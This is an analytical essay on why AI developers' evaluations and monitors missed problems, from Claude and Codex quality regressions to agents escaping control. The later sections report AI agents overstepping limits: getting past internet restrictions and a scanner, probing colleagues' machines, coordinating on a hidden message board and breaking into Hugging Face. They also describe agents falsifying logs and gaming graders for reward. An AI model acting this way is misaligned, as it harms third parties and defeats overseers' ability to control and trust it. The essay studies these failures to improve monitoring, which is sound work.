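OpenAI made similar decisions in 2026. GPT-5.3 Instant improved on emotional reliance, but its score for avoiding prohibited answers about self-harm fell from 0.923 to 0.895. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) reports no increase in bad answers about self-harm during live trials. In May, the *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reported declines on emotional reliance that were not statistically significant, and significant declines on gore (0.867 to 0.703) and prohibited sexual content (0.857 to 0.806).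 OpenAI launched the model with an extra safeguard against graphic sexual content and further restrictions for users it believed to be under 18. In both releases, the company gave weight to reassuring live results and said it would investigate why they disagreed with its offline tests.

Critics have found these measures hard to interpret. Willison complains in *GPT-5.1 system card addendum* that OpenAI gives almost no detail about what the tests contain. thezvi objects in *GPT 5.5* that the measures of mental health and self-harm record only whether the model violated a policy. An answer can flatter someone, or encourage a foolish decision, without violating a policy. The documents for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.3 Instant contain no sycophancy score, so readers cannot check whether those models kept GPT-5's improvement.

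None of these releases shows OpenAI stopping a launch because of sycophancy or emotional reliance. If it had stopped one privately, the public record would probably look the same, since a company has little reason to publish a system card for a model it never releases. The measures did affect training, through the sycophancy reward in GPT-5 and the October update, for which OpenAI consulted more than 170 mental health experts.

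Users' preferences still strongly influenced OpenAI's decisions about GPT-4o. In August 2025, the same month it published GPT-4o's much worse sycophancy score, OpenAI tried to replace the model with GPT-5. Many users protested, and The Decoder reports that the company quickly restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. OpenAI retired it on 13 February 2026, publicly explaining that only 0.1% of ChatGPT users still chose it each day. Mint's *Inside OpenAI’s decision to kill the AI model* reports that, in internal meetings, officials also cited the difficulty of containing the model's potential for harm.

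## Why did Claude's evaluations miss weeks of worse answers?

OpenAI launched its flattering model without a test for flattery. Anthropic did test how well Claude answered, yet Claude gave worse answers for weeks in the summer of 2025 and again in the spring of 2026. Both times, Anthropic investigated because users complained. It published a review of each episode, tracing the 2025 complaints to three faults in the servers that run the models and the 2026 complaints to three faults in Claude Code, its coding assistant.

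| Fault | Live | What users noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August to 4 September 2025, with the last servers fixed on 18 September | worse answers, often for a whole conversation |
| Corrupted output | 25 August to 2 September 2025 | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, syntax errors in code |
| Most probable token dropped | 25 or 26 August to 12 September 2025 | a prompt that worked on one request and failed on the next |
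| Lower reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April 2026 | an assistant that seemed less intelligent |
| Earlier reasoning erased | 26 March to 10 April 2026 | forgetfulness, repetition, odd choices of tool, usage limits that ran out early |
| Length limit | 16 to 20 April 2026 | worse code |

### The server faults of 2025

By August 2025, Anthropic had configured separate servers in preparation for letting Sonnet 4 read up to a million tokens at once. From 5 August, routing software mistakenly sent 0.8% of Sonnet 4's requests to those servers, which gave worse answers. The misrouted share rose after traffic was rebalanced on 29 August, reaching 16% in the worst hour on 31 August.

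These percentages understate how many people the fault affected, because one person sends many requests. According to Anthropic, about 30% of the people who used Claude Code in this period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. The routing was "sticky", meaning that follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so one user could get poor answers repeatedly while another saw nothing wrong. Misrouting was rarer for customers who reached Claude through other companies' clouds. It peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's.

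The wrong setting that corrupted some answers was on Anthropic's servers with TPUs, Google's AI chips. Anthropic seems to have noticed part of this fault quickly. Willison, in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, quotes a notice in which Anthropic said that an update to its serving software had made some of Opus 4.1's answers worse for 56.5 hours, until early on 28 August, and that it had rolled the update back. The models and dates match those in the later review's account of the corrupted output, so both probably describe the same fault. If so, Sonnet 4 kept producing corrupted text for about five days after Anthropic had fixed Opus 4.1.

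The dropped-token fault had a longer history. Before a model picks its next token, Anthropic's software narrows the choice to the most probable candidates. In December 2024, engineers found that this step sometimes dropped the most probable token on TPUs when randomness was set to zero. Parts of the calculation ran at different levels of numerical precision and could rank different tokens first, so the engineers added a workaround.

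In August 2025 Anthropic fixed the precision problem and removed the workaround, which its engineers thought they no longer needed. The workaround had also been hiding a bug in the compiler, the program that translates engineers' code into instructions for the chip. The bug sometimes made a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens return completely wrong results, but only with certain models and batch sizes (the number of requests that a chip processes together). Turning on debugging tools could also change the bug's behaviour, so an engineer investigating it might not see what users saw. Anthropic eventually replaced the shortcut with an exact calculation that was slightly less efficient.

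### Why the server checks missed the faults

Anthropic normally checked its servers with benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance metrics. Engineers also tried the model by hand and released changes to a small canary group first. The review doesn't specify which of these checks each fault went through, but they stopped none of the three.

Anthropic's most basic criticism of itself is that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations, in which chance variation can hide a small drop.

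Claude's ability to recover from isolated mistakes made the drop in scores smaller still. If a corrupted token puts a syntax error into a program, an agent that runs the program can read the error message and correct the line, and a benchmark that checks only the finished program then records a success. If a fault disrupts 10% of tasks and the model repairs nine in ten of them, the score falls by only about one point, but users still wait longer and pay for more tokens. The number of failed attempts per finished task would probably have risen much more than the benchmark score fell.

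Privacy rules made the complaints harder to investigate, because engineers often couldn't read the conversations behind them and so couldn't reproduce the fault. The complaints also conflicted, because all three faults were live at once from 26 August to 2 September, with different symptoms at different rates on different hardware. Sonnet 4 may have had all three. An engineer who fixed one would still have received complaints about the same model and might have concluded that the fix had failed.

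Complaints spiked on 29 August, the day of the rebalancing, but Anthropic didn't immediately connect the two. The change looked standard, and the company had no clear way to link complaints to its recent changes. A chart showing both on the same timeline would have given engineers a short list of changes to reverse, though it wouldn't have proved the cause, since Anthropic had made two other faulty changes earlier that week.

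Anthropic also had trouble confirming that it had fixed all the faults. On its status page, it described two of them as resolved on 9 September. It then noticed user reports about Opus 3 that were consistent with the compiler bug, and rolled back that model on 12 September. It did not finish deploying the corrected routing across its own platform until 16 September.

### The product changes of 2026

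Of the six faults, the lower reasoning effort was the only one whose effect Anthropic had measured in advance. In February 2026, Claude Code ran Opus 4.6 at high reasoning effort by default, and the model sometimes reasoned for so long that the application seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits on most tasks. The company judged this a good trade-off and changed the default to medium on 4 March.

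Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team said on Hacker News that the team had evaluated the change carefully, and he called medium effort a "sweet spot" for most users. That may have been true, but results for most users and most tasks are weak evidence about the hardest work, where longer reasoning probably helps most. Anthropic later reversed the change and called it the wrong tradeoff.

Usage data could easily have supported the original decision. Most users stayed on medium, even after Anthropic announced the new default in a dialog box and then added notices to make the setting clearer. Some of them may have preferred it, but a count of people who keep a default also includes everyone who doesn't know there is a choice. One person who replied to Cherny hadn't known about the new default until the quality of the output "nosedived", and lost perhaps a day of work.

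The bug that erased Claude's reasoning began as an attempt to save time and money. Claude Code normally sends the model its earlier reasoning with each new turn, so the model can see why it made an edit. Anthropic stores the processed text temporarily in a cache to avoid processing the whole conversation again each time, but removes conversations that have been inactive for a while. A user who returns to a large conversation after an hour must wait for the system to process all of it again. Anthropic decided to shorten such conversations by deleting the old reasoning once, when the user returned.

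The bug made Claude Code instead delete all but the latest block of reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session. Suppose a programmer comes back from lunch and asks Claude to tidy up a program. Claude works out that it must leave one function alone because the payment system depends on it. Under the intended design, Claude would still have that reason several turns later. With the bug, Claude could see on the next turn that it had left the function alone but not why, so it might change the function.

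This fault got through more checks than any other in the two reviews. The change passed code review by both people and software, tests of individual parts and of the whole application, automated verification and everyday use by staff. The bug appeared only after an hour of inactivity, so a ten-minute test in a new session couldn't trigger it. Many staff used a version of Claude Code for testing new features instead of the public one, and an internal experiment made the bug harder to reproduce. A separate change to how the application displayed reasoning hid the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested public versions. Anthropic needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

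Some people work mostly in stale sessions, which the company calls a corner case. Willison counted 11 sessions that he had left open for an hour or more, and estimates that he spends more time prompting in such sessions than in new ones. A test suite built mainly from new sessions would therefore have represented a minority of his work.

Anthropic released the length limit on 16 April after several weeks of internal testing, in which the evaluations it had chosen showed no decline. The limit was an instruction to write at most 25 words between tool uses and at most 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more detail. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One of these showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company removed the limit on 20 April.

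Anthropic did not publish the number of questions in that evaluation, and a 3-point drop can take several hundred questions to detect reliably. When a developer runs many tests, the score on one will sometimes drop by chance. Chance is less likely here because two models dropped by the same amount, though both may have answered the same few questions wrongly. Live scores would also have been hard to interpret, because Anthropic introduced the limit on the same day as Opus 4.7. Comparing that week with the previous one would have mixed the effect of the limit with that of the new model.

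All three changes could reduce computation per user, and some customers suspect this was the real motive. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* quotes one who called the delay in idle sessions "a convenient excuse" for cutting costs. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline*, reports that the company admitted demand had stretched its infrastructure but insisted the faults had specific technical causes. Both can be true, because a company short of computing power has more reason to try changes that save some. It can also measure the savings immediately, while a loss of quality may take weeks to establish.

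### What would have shown each fault

Anthropic proposed several new measures and checks after each episode. The right-hand column below lists others that it did not propose, inferred from its account with hindsight.

| Fault | What Anthropic proposed | What else might have shown it |
|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | continuous quality evaluations on production systems | quality by server pool; a count of short requests that reach long-document servers |
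| Corrupted output | tests for unexpected characters before release | the share of generated code with syntax errors, by model |
| Most probable token dropped | evaluations that better separate working from broken implementations | a comparison of the shortcut with an exact calculation, at many batch sizes |
| Lower reasoning effort | broader evaluations, a trial period and a gradual release | an A/B test that reports hard tasks separately |
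| Earlier reasoning erased | more staff on the public version; a better automated code reviewer | cache misses per turn in resumed sessions |
| Length limit | broad evaluations of each model for every prompt change, and tests that remove one line at a time | an A/B test of the same model with and without the limit |

Even with continuous evaluations, Anthropic would have found the routing fault late unless it had also split the results by server pool. At first, too few requests were misrouted to lower an overall score noticeably. In the worst hour, 26 days after the fault began, about 160 of every 1,000 test questions would have gone to the wrong servers, and a serious loss of quality on those servers could have been visible in the overall score.

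Counting misrouted requests would have been much easier, because it doesn't require grading answers. Routing software has access to each request's length and destination. The number of short requests sent to long-document servers should have been close to zero, and it would have jumped on 5 August. But an engineer would have needed to think of this particular mistake beforehand, whereas a quality score can fall because of mistakes that nobody predicted.

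Cache misses could also have revealed the erased reasoning. A miss occurs when the system can't find the processed text in its cache and has to compute it again. Normally, the first turn after a long break misses the cache, but later turns mostly don't. With the bug, Claude Code kept removing text from the conversation, so each new request no longer matched the stored one and the misses continued. Anthropic thinks this explains separate complaints that usage limits were running out too fast.

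The company says it manages its use of the cache carefully, so it probably had the necessary data, but it doesn't say whether anyone looked at resumed sessions separately. If someone had, they could have found a fault in the model's behaviour from an ordinary service metric, without reading or grading any answers. The same metric would not have helped detect the problem with the length limit, which made the code worse while making the assistant cheaper to run.

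Anthropic tested only one of its remedies, the automated code reviewer, on the original fault. It gave the tool the faulty code and the code it depended on. The tool found the caching bug when it used Opus 4.7 but not when it used Opus 4.6. The test covered a single bug, and engineers already knew which change contained it. It also didn't measure how many harmless changes the tool would have flagged. Opus 4.7 was not yet public when the bug was released.

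### Would the remedies of 2025 have caught the faults of 2026?

In response to the 2025 faults in the model servers, Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations, continuous evaluations on production systems, and better tools for investigating user reports while protecting privacy.

An evaluation that sends questions straight to the servers would have missed all of the 2026 faults, because Claude Code introduced them before its requests reached the servers. It chose the lower effort, deleted the reasoning and added the length limit. Programs that called the models directly still got normal answers, and the models answered Claude Code's faulty requests correctly given what those requests contained.

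The server-level work may still have helped. Anthropic says that in 2026 it could immediately confirm that the servers were unaffected. It doesn't credit the evaluations it had promised the year before, but they were meant to answer that kind of question. A reliable negative result saves engineers from searching the wrong part of the system, as long as they don't take it to mean users are mistaken.

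Continuous evaluations would have been more likely to catch the worse answers if Anthropic had run them through the public version of Claude Code with its default settings. They would then have tested Claude with the lower effort setting and the length limit, although detecting a small drop in quality would have taken many tasks. They would still have missed the erased reasoning unless some test sessions stayed idle for an hour and then continued for several turns.

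Results from MarginLab, an outside company, give some idea of what product-level testing can achieve. MarginLab runs Claude Code on 50 programming tasks every day and publishes the share it completes. On 6 April 2026, when both the lower effort and the bug that erased reasoning were live, StanAngeloff noted in *Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks with the Feb updates* that MarginLab's status for Claude Code was "Nominal".

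The size of the test partly explains this. According to *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*, a change must exceed about 13.8 points to count as significant with 50 tasks, 4.8 points with the 350 run in a week, and 2.3 points with 1,400. The length limit lasted four days, long enough to run 200 tasks, which gives a threshold of about 7 points. A 3-point drop would therefore have gone unnoticed. More tasks might not have helped detect the erased reasoning, because a benchmark task normally runs from start to finish without a break.

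MarginLab's test can find slower changes. Early in 2026, qwesr123 pointed out in *Claude Code daily benchmarks for degradation tracking* that the test showed a statistically significant drop of about 4% over a month. Anthropic could run many more tasks each day than an outside project that pays for its own access.

The promised tools for handling user reports don't seem to have solved the problem of recognising a real decline. In its 2025 review, Anthropic wrote that the first complaints were hard to tell from normal variation in feedback. In 2026 it wrote almost the same thing about complaints it had been investigating since early March. LeadDev quotes Rajesh Jethwa, chief technology officer of the consultancy Digiterre, as saying that the 2026 review appeared roughly seven weeks after the first of the three changes.

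Some users provided much more detailed evidence than a complaint. Stella Laurenzo, who directs AI work at the chip company AMD, analysed the logs of 6,852 Claude Code sessions, which included 234,760 tool calls. InfoQ reports that she found Claude had shifted from reading code first to editing it first. TechRadar's *Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks* reports that she also counted how often Claude gave up early, avoided responsibility or asked for permission it didn't need. The count rose from zero in early March to about ten a day afterwards.

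That timing fits the lower reasoning effort, but the logs aren't enough to establish the cause, because they covered one group of engineers, whose projects may also have changed. Laurenzo also reported that the model had begun reasoning less in February, before the first of Anthropic's three faults. Cherny replied that Claude Code had stopped saving the model's reasoning in users' logs that month, which could have made reasoning look shorter than it was. He also mentioned a mode, introduced on 9 February, in which the model sets how long it reasons. Anthropic's review doesn't discuss that mode, so it leaves the complaints about February partly unexplained.

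Other outside measurements were less useful. Nolan reports that the head of the security firm TrustedSec claimed a 47% drop in code quality, based on defects, security problems and completed tasks. The figure can't be compared with Anthropic's 3% without knowing how his team combined these measures. Nolan also cites tests by Veracode, which sells code-security tools, in which Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of tasks, against 51% for the older Opus 4.1. This difference is tiny and is between two models, so it is almost no evidence that Claude Code had got worse.

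Anthropic could have calculated behaviour measures like Laurenzo's across all its users, and its privacy rules need not have prevented this. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) presents a privacy-preserving analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, or roughly 1,900 a day. It counts a session as successful if the user achieved their goal, with evidence such as passing tests. If 70% of sessions succeed, the daily success rate has a standard error of about one percentage point, so a fall of several points would stand out.

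Anthropic published this analysis in June as research on how people work with agents, not as a monitoring tool. To catch that spring's faults, the company would have needed to run it daily and break down the results by software version, effort setting and idle time. It would also have needed to rely on the software's success ratings, which could be wrong more often in long, complicated sessions.

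### OpenAI's investigation of Codex

In the autumn of 2025, users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, made similar complaints. They reported worse results since around the launch of a new model, GPT-5-Codex, on 15 September. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes OpenAI's investigation, which began even though neither the staff's own experience nor the main product metrics showed a problem.

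OpenAI's Codex team first changed the feedback command so that engineers could trace a reported conversation to the exact hardware that had produced it. Two months earlier, Anthropic had lacked a similar way to connect complaints to changes. OpenAI also moved all its employees to the same setup as outside users until the investigation ended, a stronger step than Anthropic's later promise to move a larger share of its staff. OpenAI then removed more than 60 feature flags, which turn parts of the software on for only some users. When a flag is set differently for staff and customers, staff may not see a fault that affects customers.

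OpenAI then looked for differences between slices of its traffic by training models to predict whether users kept using Codex from one hour to the next, based on factors such as software version, time of day, server cluster and hardware type. Older hardware did slightly worse in evaluations, and the predictions partly supported this, so OpenAI stopped using that hardware.

How often people return was a poor sign of whether ChatGPT's users were doing well, but it is more informative for comparing types of server. Users don't choose the hardware that handles their requests and usually can't tell which type it is, so if people on one type of server leave sooner than otherwise similar people on another, the server is a plausible reason.

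The investigation also found a bug in how Codex restricted the model's choice of tokens, which could make the model switch languages mid-sentence. OpenAI believed the bug affected less than 0.25% of sessions. Like the stray Thai words in Claude's answers, these switches were rare overall but obvious to the users who saw them.

Part of the decline came from changes in use. When a conversation nearly fills the model's context window, Codex has the model summarise it and continues from the summary. OpenAI's evaluations confirmed that performance fell as the number of summaries in a session grew, and a growing share of sessions used them. Codex could therefore get worse for its average user while its score on every fixed test stayed the same. OpenAI improved the summaries and added a warning about long conversations.

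Response times were also an incomplete measure. OpenAI measured shorter delays over time, but users complained that tasks took much longer. In a few of the reported sessions, the model was retrying a task and allowing more time on each attempt, so the whole task could become slow even if each request was fast.

OpenAI concluded that it had found several small faults and some shifts in behaviour, but no single large fault. It set up a permanent team to study how well Codex works in real use. At least one fault remained. *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, by the Codex user johnzfitch, describes a security feature that OpenAI had shipped on 1 October in version 0.43 of the application. When Codex started, the feature deleted settings that tell other programs where to find their software libraries. Some programs that Codex then launched fell back on slower libraries without reporting an error. In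 johnzfitch's test, one calculation took 2.71 seconds with the fault and 0.239 seconds without it.

The fault affected only people with particular setups, and it appeared two weeks after the complaints began, so it can't explain most of them. But OpenAI had evaluated every version of the application from 0.40 onwards, including the faulty one, and reported no drop in performance, probably because its test machines didn't rely on the deleted settings. OpenAI merged a fix on 9 January 2026, a day after the user johnzfitch reported the cause, and thanked them by name in the release notes.

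## Which signals matter when a model acts on its own?

Claude Code and Codex became worse at the work their users gave them. An agent can also do its work well but use accounts, files or systems without permission. A test that scores only the finished work would count this as a success. To notice the problem, a developer has to look at the agent's steps, often many of them together.

### Why checking single steps isn't enough

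In 2026, OpenAI suspended its staff's access to a research model built to work unattended for long periods. OpenAI's review, published on 20 July, describes failures that its evaluations had not captured. In one case, the model found a better way to train a small language model for a public contest. It was instructed to post the result only on Slack, but the contest instructions were to post results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. After an hour of trying, the model got past the restrictions on its internet access and posted the result on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen the method and used it. Earlier models had given up when they met such restrictions, so developers designing tests around those models had little reason to cover what happens when a model keeps trying.

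In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem it was working on. When an automated scanner blocked its first attempt, the model changed its approach so that the scanner no longer detected it. Each step could look acceptable on its own, although nobody would have approved the result. The model wrote, both to the user and in its reasoning, that it was trying to get past the scanner.

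Long tasks give an agent more chances to do something it shouldn't. Suppose each step has a 1 in 1,000 chance of crossing a limit. The chance that a run of n steps crosses at least one is

1 − 0.999ⁿ

If an agent has a 0.1% chance of misbehaving at each step, independently of the other steps, the chance that it misbehaves at least once is about 1% over ten steps and 63% over 1,000. A developer that tested only ten-step tasks would rarely see the problem, and could release an agent that misbehaves in most 1,000-step sessions.

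False alarms accumulate in the same way. A checker that judges each step separately and wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless steps would interrupt 63% of harmless 1,000-step sessions. The developer could make the checker less sensitive, but it would then miss more steps that are only slightly odd.

A monitor that considers a model's steps together can use evidence that is weak in any single step. Suppose one session in 1,000 involves misbehaviour, and a certain odd step is twice as likely in those sessions as in others. Seeing that step raises the chance of misbehaviour from 0.1% to only 0.2%. Ten different odd steps of this kind raise it to about 51% if they are independent. The real figure would usually be lower because one broken tool can cause several odd steps at once.

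OpenAI also found that its models remembered instructions less well over long runs. Training the research model to remember them better kept it within its limits for longer. Short tests can't reveal this problem, so a developer could monitor how often agents still follow an early instruction after 100 or 1,000 steps.

### The replay test

OpenAI tested its new safeguards, including the trajectory monitor, by rerunning the model in a small set of recreated situations where it had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the missed actions to be of low severity. By the time of the review, several weeks after staff began to regain access, OpenAI had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards.

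OpenAI did not publish the number of replays. If it ran only 20 and the monitor missed nothing severe, the true rate of severe misses in such situations could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. The model also behaves somewhat randomly, so it didn't always repeat the original misbehaviour. Because OpenAI chose situations it already knew about, the test is weak evidence about new kinds of failure.

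The misses also raise a question about how to judge severity. In one, the model explored other running machines without a good reason and tried, unsuccessfully, to get into some that belonged to other employees. In another, it ran a command that would have shut down every program it had permission to stop on a machine, but the command timed out. OpenAI counted both as low-severity, which is reasonable if severity means the harm done. The second case looks worse if severity means the harm the action could have done, since the same command might work next time. A developer that wants early warnings should probably rate what the model attempted as well as what happened.

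### The signals before the Hugging Face breach

On the day OpenAI published this review, it found evidence that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The agents had been working on ExploitGym, an evaluation in which they try to find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability, but it meant to keep the agents away from the internet and from one another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the company was already monitoring model reasoning in most of its internal coding agents and many of its large training runs, but not in these evaluations.

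OpenAI still had several warnings. The last column of this table is a judgement based on the company's account, not its own classification.

| Date in 2026 | Signal | Response | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Leaders handling the July outage were unaware of the message board | Partly understood but not escalated |
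| 27 June | A security tool detected scanning of the research network | Staff traced it to the evaluation and advised that the run need not stop | Measured but misread |
| 5 July | An alert followed an outage of the internal software store | Staff repaired the store, and evaluations resumed on 7 July | Measured but misread |
| 8 to 13 July | Agents regained internet access, organised themselves and broke into Hugging Face | None at the time | Unmeasured |
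| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual account activity | Staff stopped the evaluation and traced the breach the next day | Recognised, but too late |

The May sighting is the hardest to classify. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* says that OpenAI "knew" its models were reaching the open internet. OpenAI's technical report says only that an internal team saw an agent using the message board and saw instances of forbidden internet access. The company says it did not yet understand the wider implications, and it doesn't explain whom the team told. The team noticed the activity fairly quickly, about two weeks after the first message on the board, which dates from 12 May. But the information did not reach the people who needed it in the more than six weeks between the sighting and the breach.

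In June, the security tool flagged the scanning and staff correctly identified its source, but they wrongly thought it could safely continue. The setting probably made this mistake easier to make, because agents in a hacking evaluation are expected to search for weaknesses. Staff needed to know whether the agents were attacking only the systems assigned to them. A developer can measure this by listing the systems that each evaluation may contact and counting every attempt to reach anything else. By the time of the alert, agents had gained administrator access to the software store. According to OpenAI's account, responders discovered this on 5 July.

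The July alert began with a service metric. The agents had used the store so heavily that it stopped working late on 4 July. Responders found unauthorised accounts and programs, took the store offline and repaired the weakness they had identified. Rebuilding the store also erased the agents' messages. Those in charge didn't recognise that the communication between agents was important, so they treated the incident more as a damaged system than as a change in the agents' behaviour. Agents reached the internet again just after midnight UTC on 8 July and set up a new message board later that day.

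The outage had pointed to another possible metric, the number of new entries in the store. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a review by two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, provides evidence for its value. A copy of the part of the store that served as the main message board contained about 20 million files and folders. About 1.2 million were pieces of messages or files that agents had sent to one another. From a first look at the rest, the reviewers thought fewer than 5% came from ordinary use. An alert on unusual growth could therefore have caught the activity without anyone reading a message. This is easier to see in hindsight, though the same kind of overload had broken the store only days before.

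About 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents on the new board joined the attack on Hugging Face. In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) notes that OpenAI did not learn of the breach until a week after it happened. She concludes that the company's monitoring was inadequate because it did not alert the researchers running the evaluation.

Even after the security tool raised the alert of 19 July at 12:03 UTC, staff did not begin stopping the evaluation until 17:37, about five and a half hours later. According to OpenAI's timeline, agents read 956 stored secrets during that time, including login details for the security tool's own sensors, and gained full control of a machine beneath the software store. The time from detection to stopping is especially important for agents, because an agent that can interfere with the monitor may be able to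 prevent the next alert. Under the 30-minute rule that OpenAI adopted in August, staff would have had to clear a severe alert or pause the run well before the agents reached the secrets.

OpenAI's two accounts differ slightly in how much blame the company accepts. The technical report says some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while the shorter account published the same day says they "should" have.

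### Counting events without severity

After the breach, OpenAI used AI monitors to review agents' reasoning from one of the training runs behind the main model involved. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly constant, but the rate of serious cases, such as agents sharing data they should not have, rose sharply.

A monitor could miss this, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a developer counts unauthorised messages per 10,000 runs, early and late in training.

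| | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Mild messages | 99 | 80 |
| Serious messages | 1 | 20 |
| All messages | 100 | 100 |
| Weighted total, with a serious message counting as 50 mild ones | 149 | 1,080 |

An alert based on all messages would never go off, because the total stays at 100 even as serious messages rise from 1 to 20. If the number of mild messages had not fallen, the total would still have risen by only 19, which is less than twice its usual chance variation of about 10. A separate count of serious messages would show an increase far too large to be chance.

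The weighted total rises about sevenfold, so it would also have worked here. But someone has to decide that one serious message counts as much as 50 mild ones, and a fall in mild messages could still cancel a rise in serious ones. Separate counts avoid both problems and let a developer set a different threshold for each level, which for the worst behaviour may be a single case.

Severity is hard to judge when a behaviour is new. The first message on the board, in May, just asked whether another agent could upload a missing file, but it mattered because agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart had found a way to communicate. A grader who read only the message would probably have missed this. A severity scale for agents therefore has to consider what an action makes possible as well as its immediate effect.

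Training rewards were a poor warning sign because agents could earn them by misbehaving. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), one agent got unauthorised access to a program it was supposed to recreate, copied the answer and received a positive reward. OpenAI also found that agents increasingly probed the systems around them during one training run, especially when their proper tools were unavailable. An engineer watching only the average reward could have mistaken this for progress. Users' thumbs-up clicks in ChatGPT had similarly misled OpenAI a year earlier.

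The type of task would have been more informative. Of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model. These made up 22% of the tasks but 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board. A task that no model had solved was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had:

(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

Agents were also more likely to join the board when OpenAI let them reason for longer. A developer could have used both facts to decide which runs to check first, since it knew in advance which tasks its models had failed and how much reasoning it allowed.

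An unexpected success on one of these tasks would also be worth checking. The agents had found a way to produce the expected answers without solving the tasks properly, and OpenAI's grader would have accepted those answers because it didn't check the method. The agents didn't know this, and they spent most of their effort, including the attack on Hugging Face, learning how to pass a stricter grader whose existence they had wrongly inferred from the published evaluation. A chart of test scores would not have shown that effort.

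### What the agents' reasoning revealed

The agents often wrote down that they were exceeding their instructions. METR found one that reasoned, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Such doubts rarely stopped them. Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% quickly joined in. A few refused, and one called the activity "clearly unethical". Refusals like this could be useful to a monitor because the agent describes the problem plainly.

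None of the agents reported the problem. METR searched about 1,300 transcripts and found only three to six cases in which an agent even considered alerting a person or making an outside report. Some of these agents thought it wasn't their task, and others saw no easy way to do it. A developer could give agents a channel for reporting unauthorised activity and monitor how often they use it, although these results suggest that many would need training to use it.

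Reasoning may also have been a more reliable record than the log of actions. The agents wanted to hide their cheating from an imagined grader, so they developed ways to falsify the recorded results of their commands. METR found such falsification in about 7% of the transcripts, all in small tests. The agents showed little interest in disguising their reasoning, however. METR isn't sure why, but suggests they may have learned not to worry about graders reading it, since OpenAI tries to avoid training on it. If so, a developer that starts rewarding models for innocent-looking reasoning could lose this signal.

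METR found false results in the transcripts that OpenAI provided, but OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed to falsify records affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. Both statements can be true only if the monitors read a different record or OpenAI didn't count these tests as attempts. This matters because a monitor that checks actions needs a log that agents can't change.

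The transcripts also take a lot of reading, since many ran to millions of tokens. METR gave most of this work to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the breach. These reviewing agents made errors that the researchers didn't catch for some time, and they often accepted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. In one case, an agent submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with a harmless-sounding description, and the first reviewer didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When METR asked a second reviewer to check, it suggested that the first might have overstated the concern, because other agents had approved the change. A live monitor that uses a similar model could make the same mistake.

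METR estimates that reading the transcripts used about $400,000 of computing credits over six days, or roughly $300 per transcript. It analysed many of them more than once, so a single automatic check would cost far less. But OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these evaluations, and a developer has to pay to monitor all of them, not just those that later prove important.

### Would the current monitor have caught the breach in time?

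OpenAI says its current reasoning monitor would have caught the early activity and paged the security team more than a day before the breach. The timeline makes this plausible. Agents regained internet access at 00:06 on 8 July, and the first confirmed extraction of data from Hugging Face's servers came at 04:38 UTC on 11 July. The monitor would therefore have had about 52 hours to detect something and still page staff a day before the breach. During that time, the agents also set up the new message board and broke out of the restricted environments in which OpenAI ran them.

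METR's evidence supports part of the claim, since the agents described much of this activity openly. But METR and Redwood did not test the claim. They had agreed with OpenAI that the effectiveness of its safeguards was outside the scope of their investigation, and they had not seen OpenAI's report before publication. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR and Redwood's report, although METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what the text explains.

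Hindsight makes the claim harder to assess. OpenAI says it used what it learned in the investigation to make its retrospective monitors better at finding the kinds of behaviour in this incident. If its current monitor includes those improvements, testing it on the July transcripts shows how well it recognises a known problem, but not how well the version available on 7 July would have recognised a new one.

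OpenAI also hasn't said how many false alarms the monitor would have raised. For example, if 20,000 agents were running and 50 of them had joined the message board, a monitor that flagged 90% of those 50 and 1% of the others would produce 45 real flags and about 200 false ones. Staff would need to recognise only one real flag to discover the board, but that could be difficult in a hacking evaluation. Every agent had permission to attack something, so an agent's reasoning could look alarming even when it was following instructions.

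Paging staff would have helped only if they had then stopped the run, which they did not do after the June alert. OpenAI's monitor quickly flagged the September breach, which is better evidence that it can detect problems than a test on old transcripts, but staff were slow to stop that run too.

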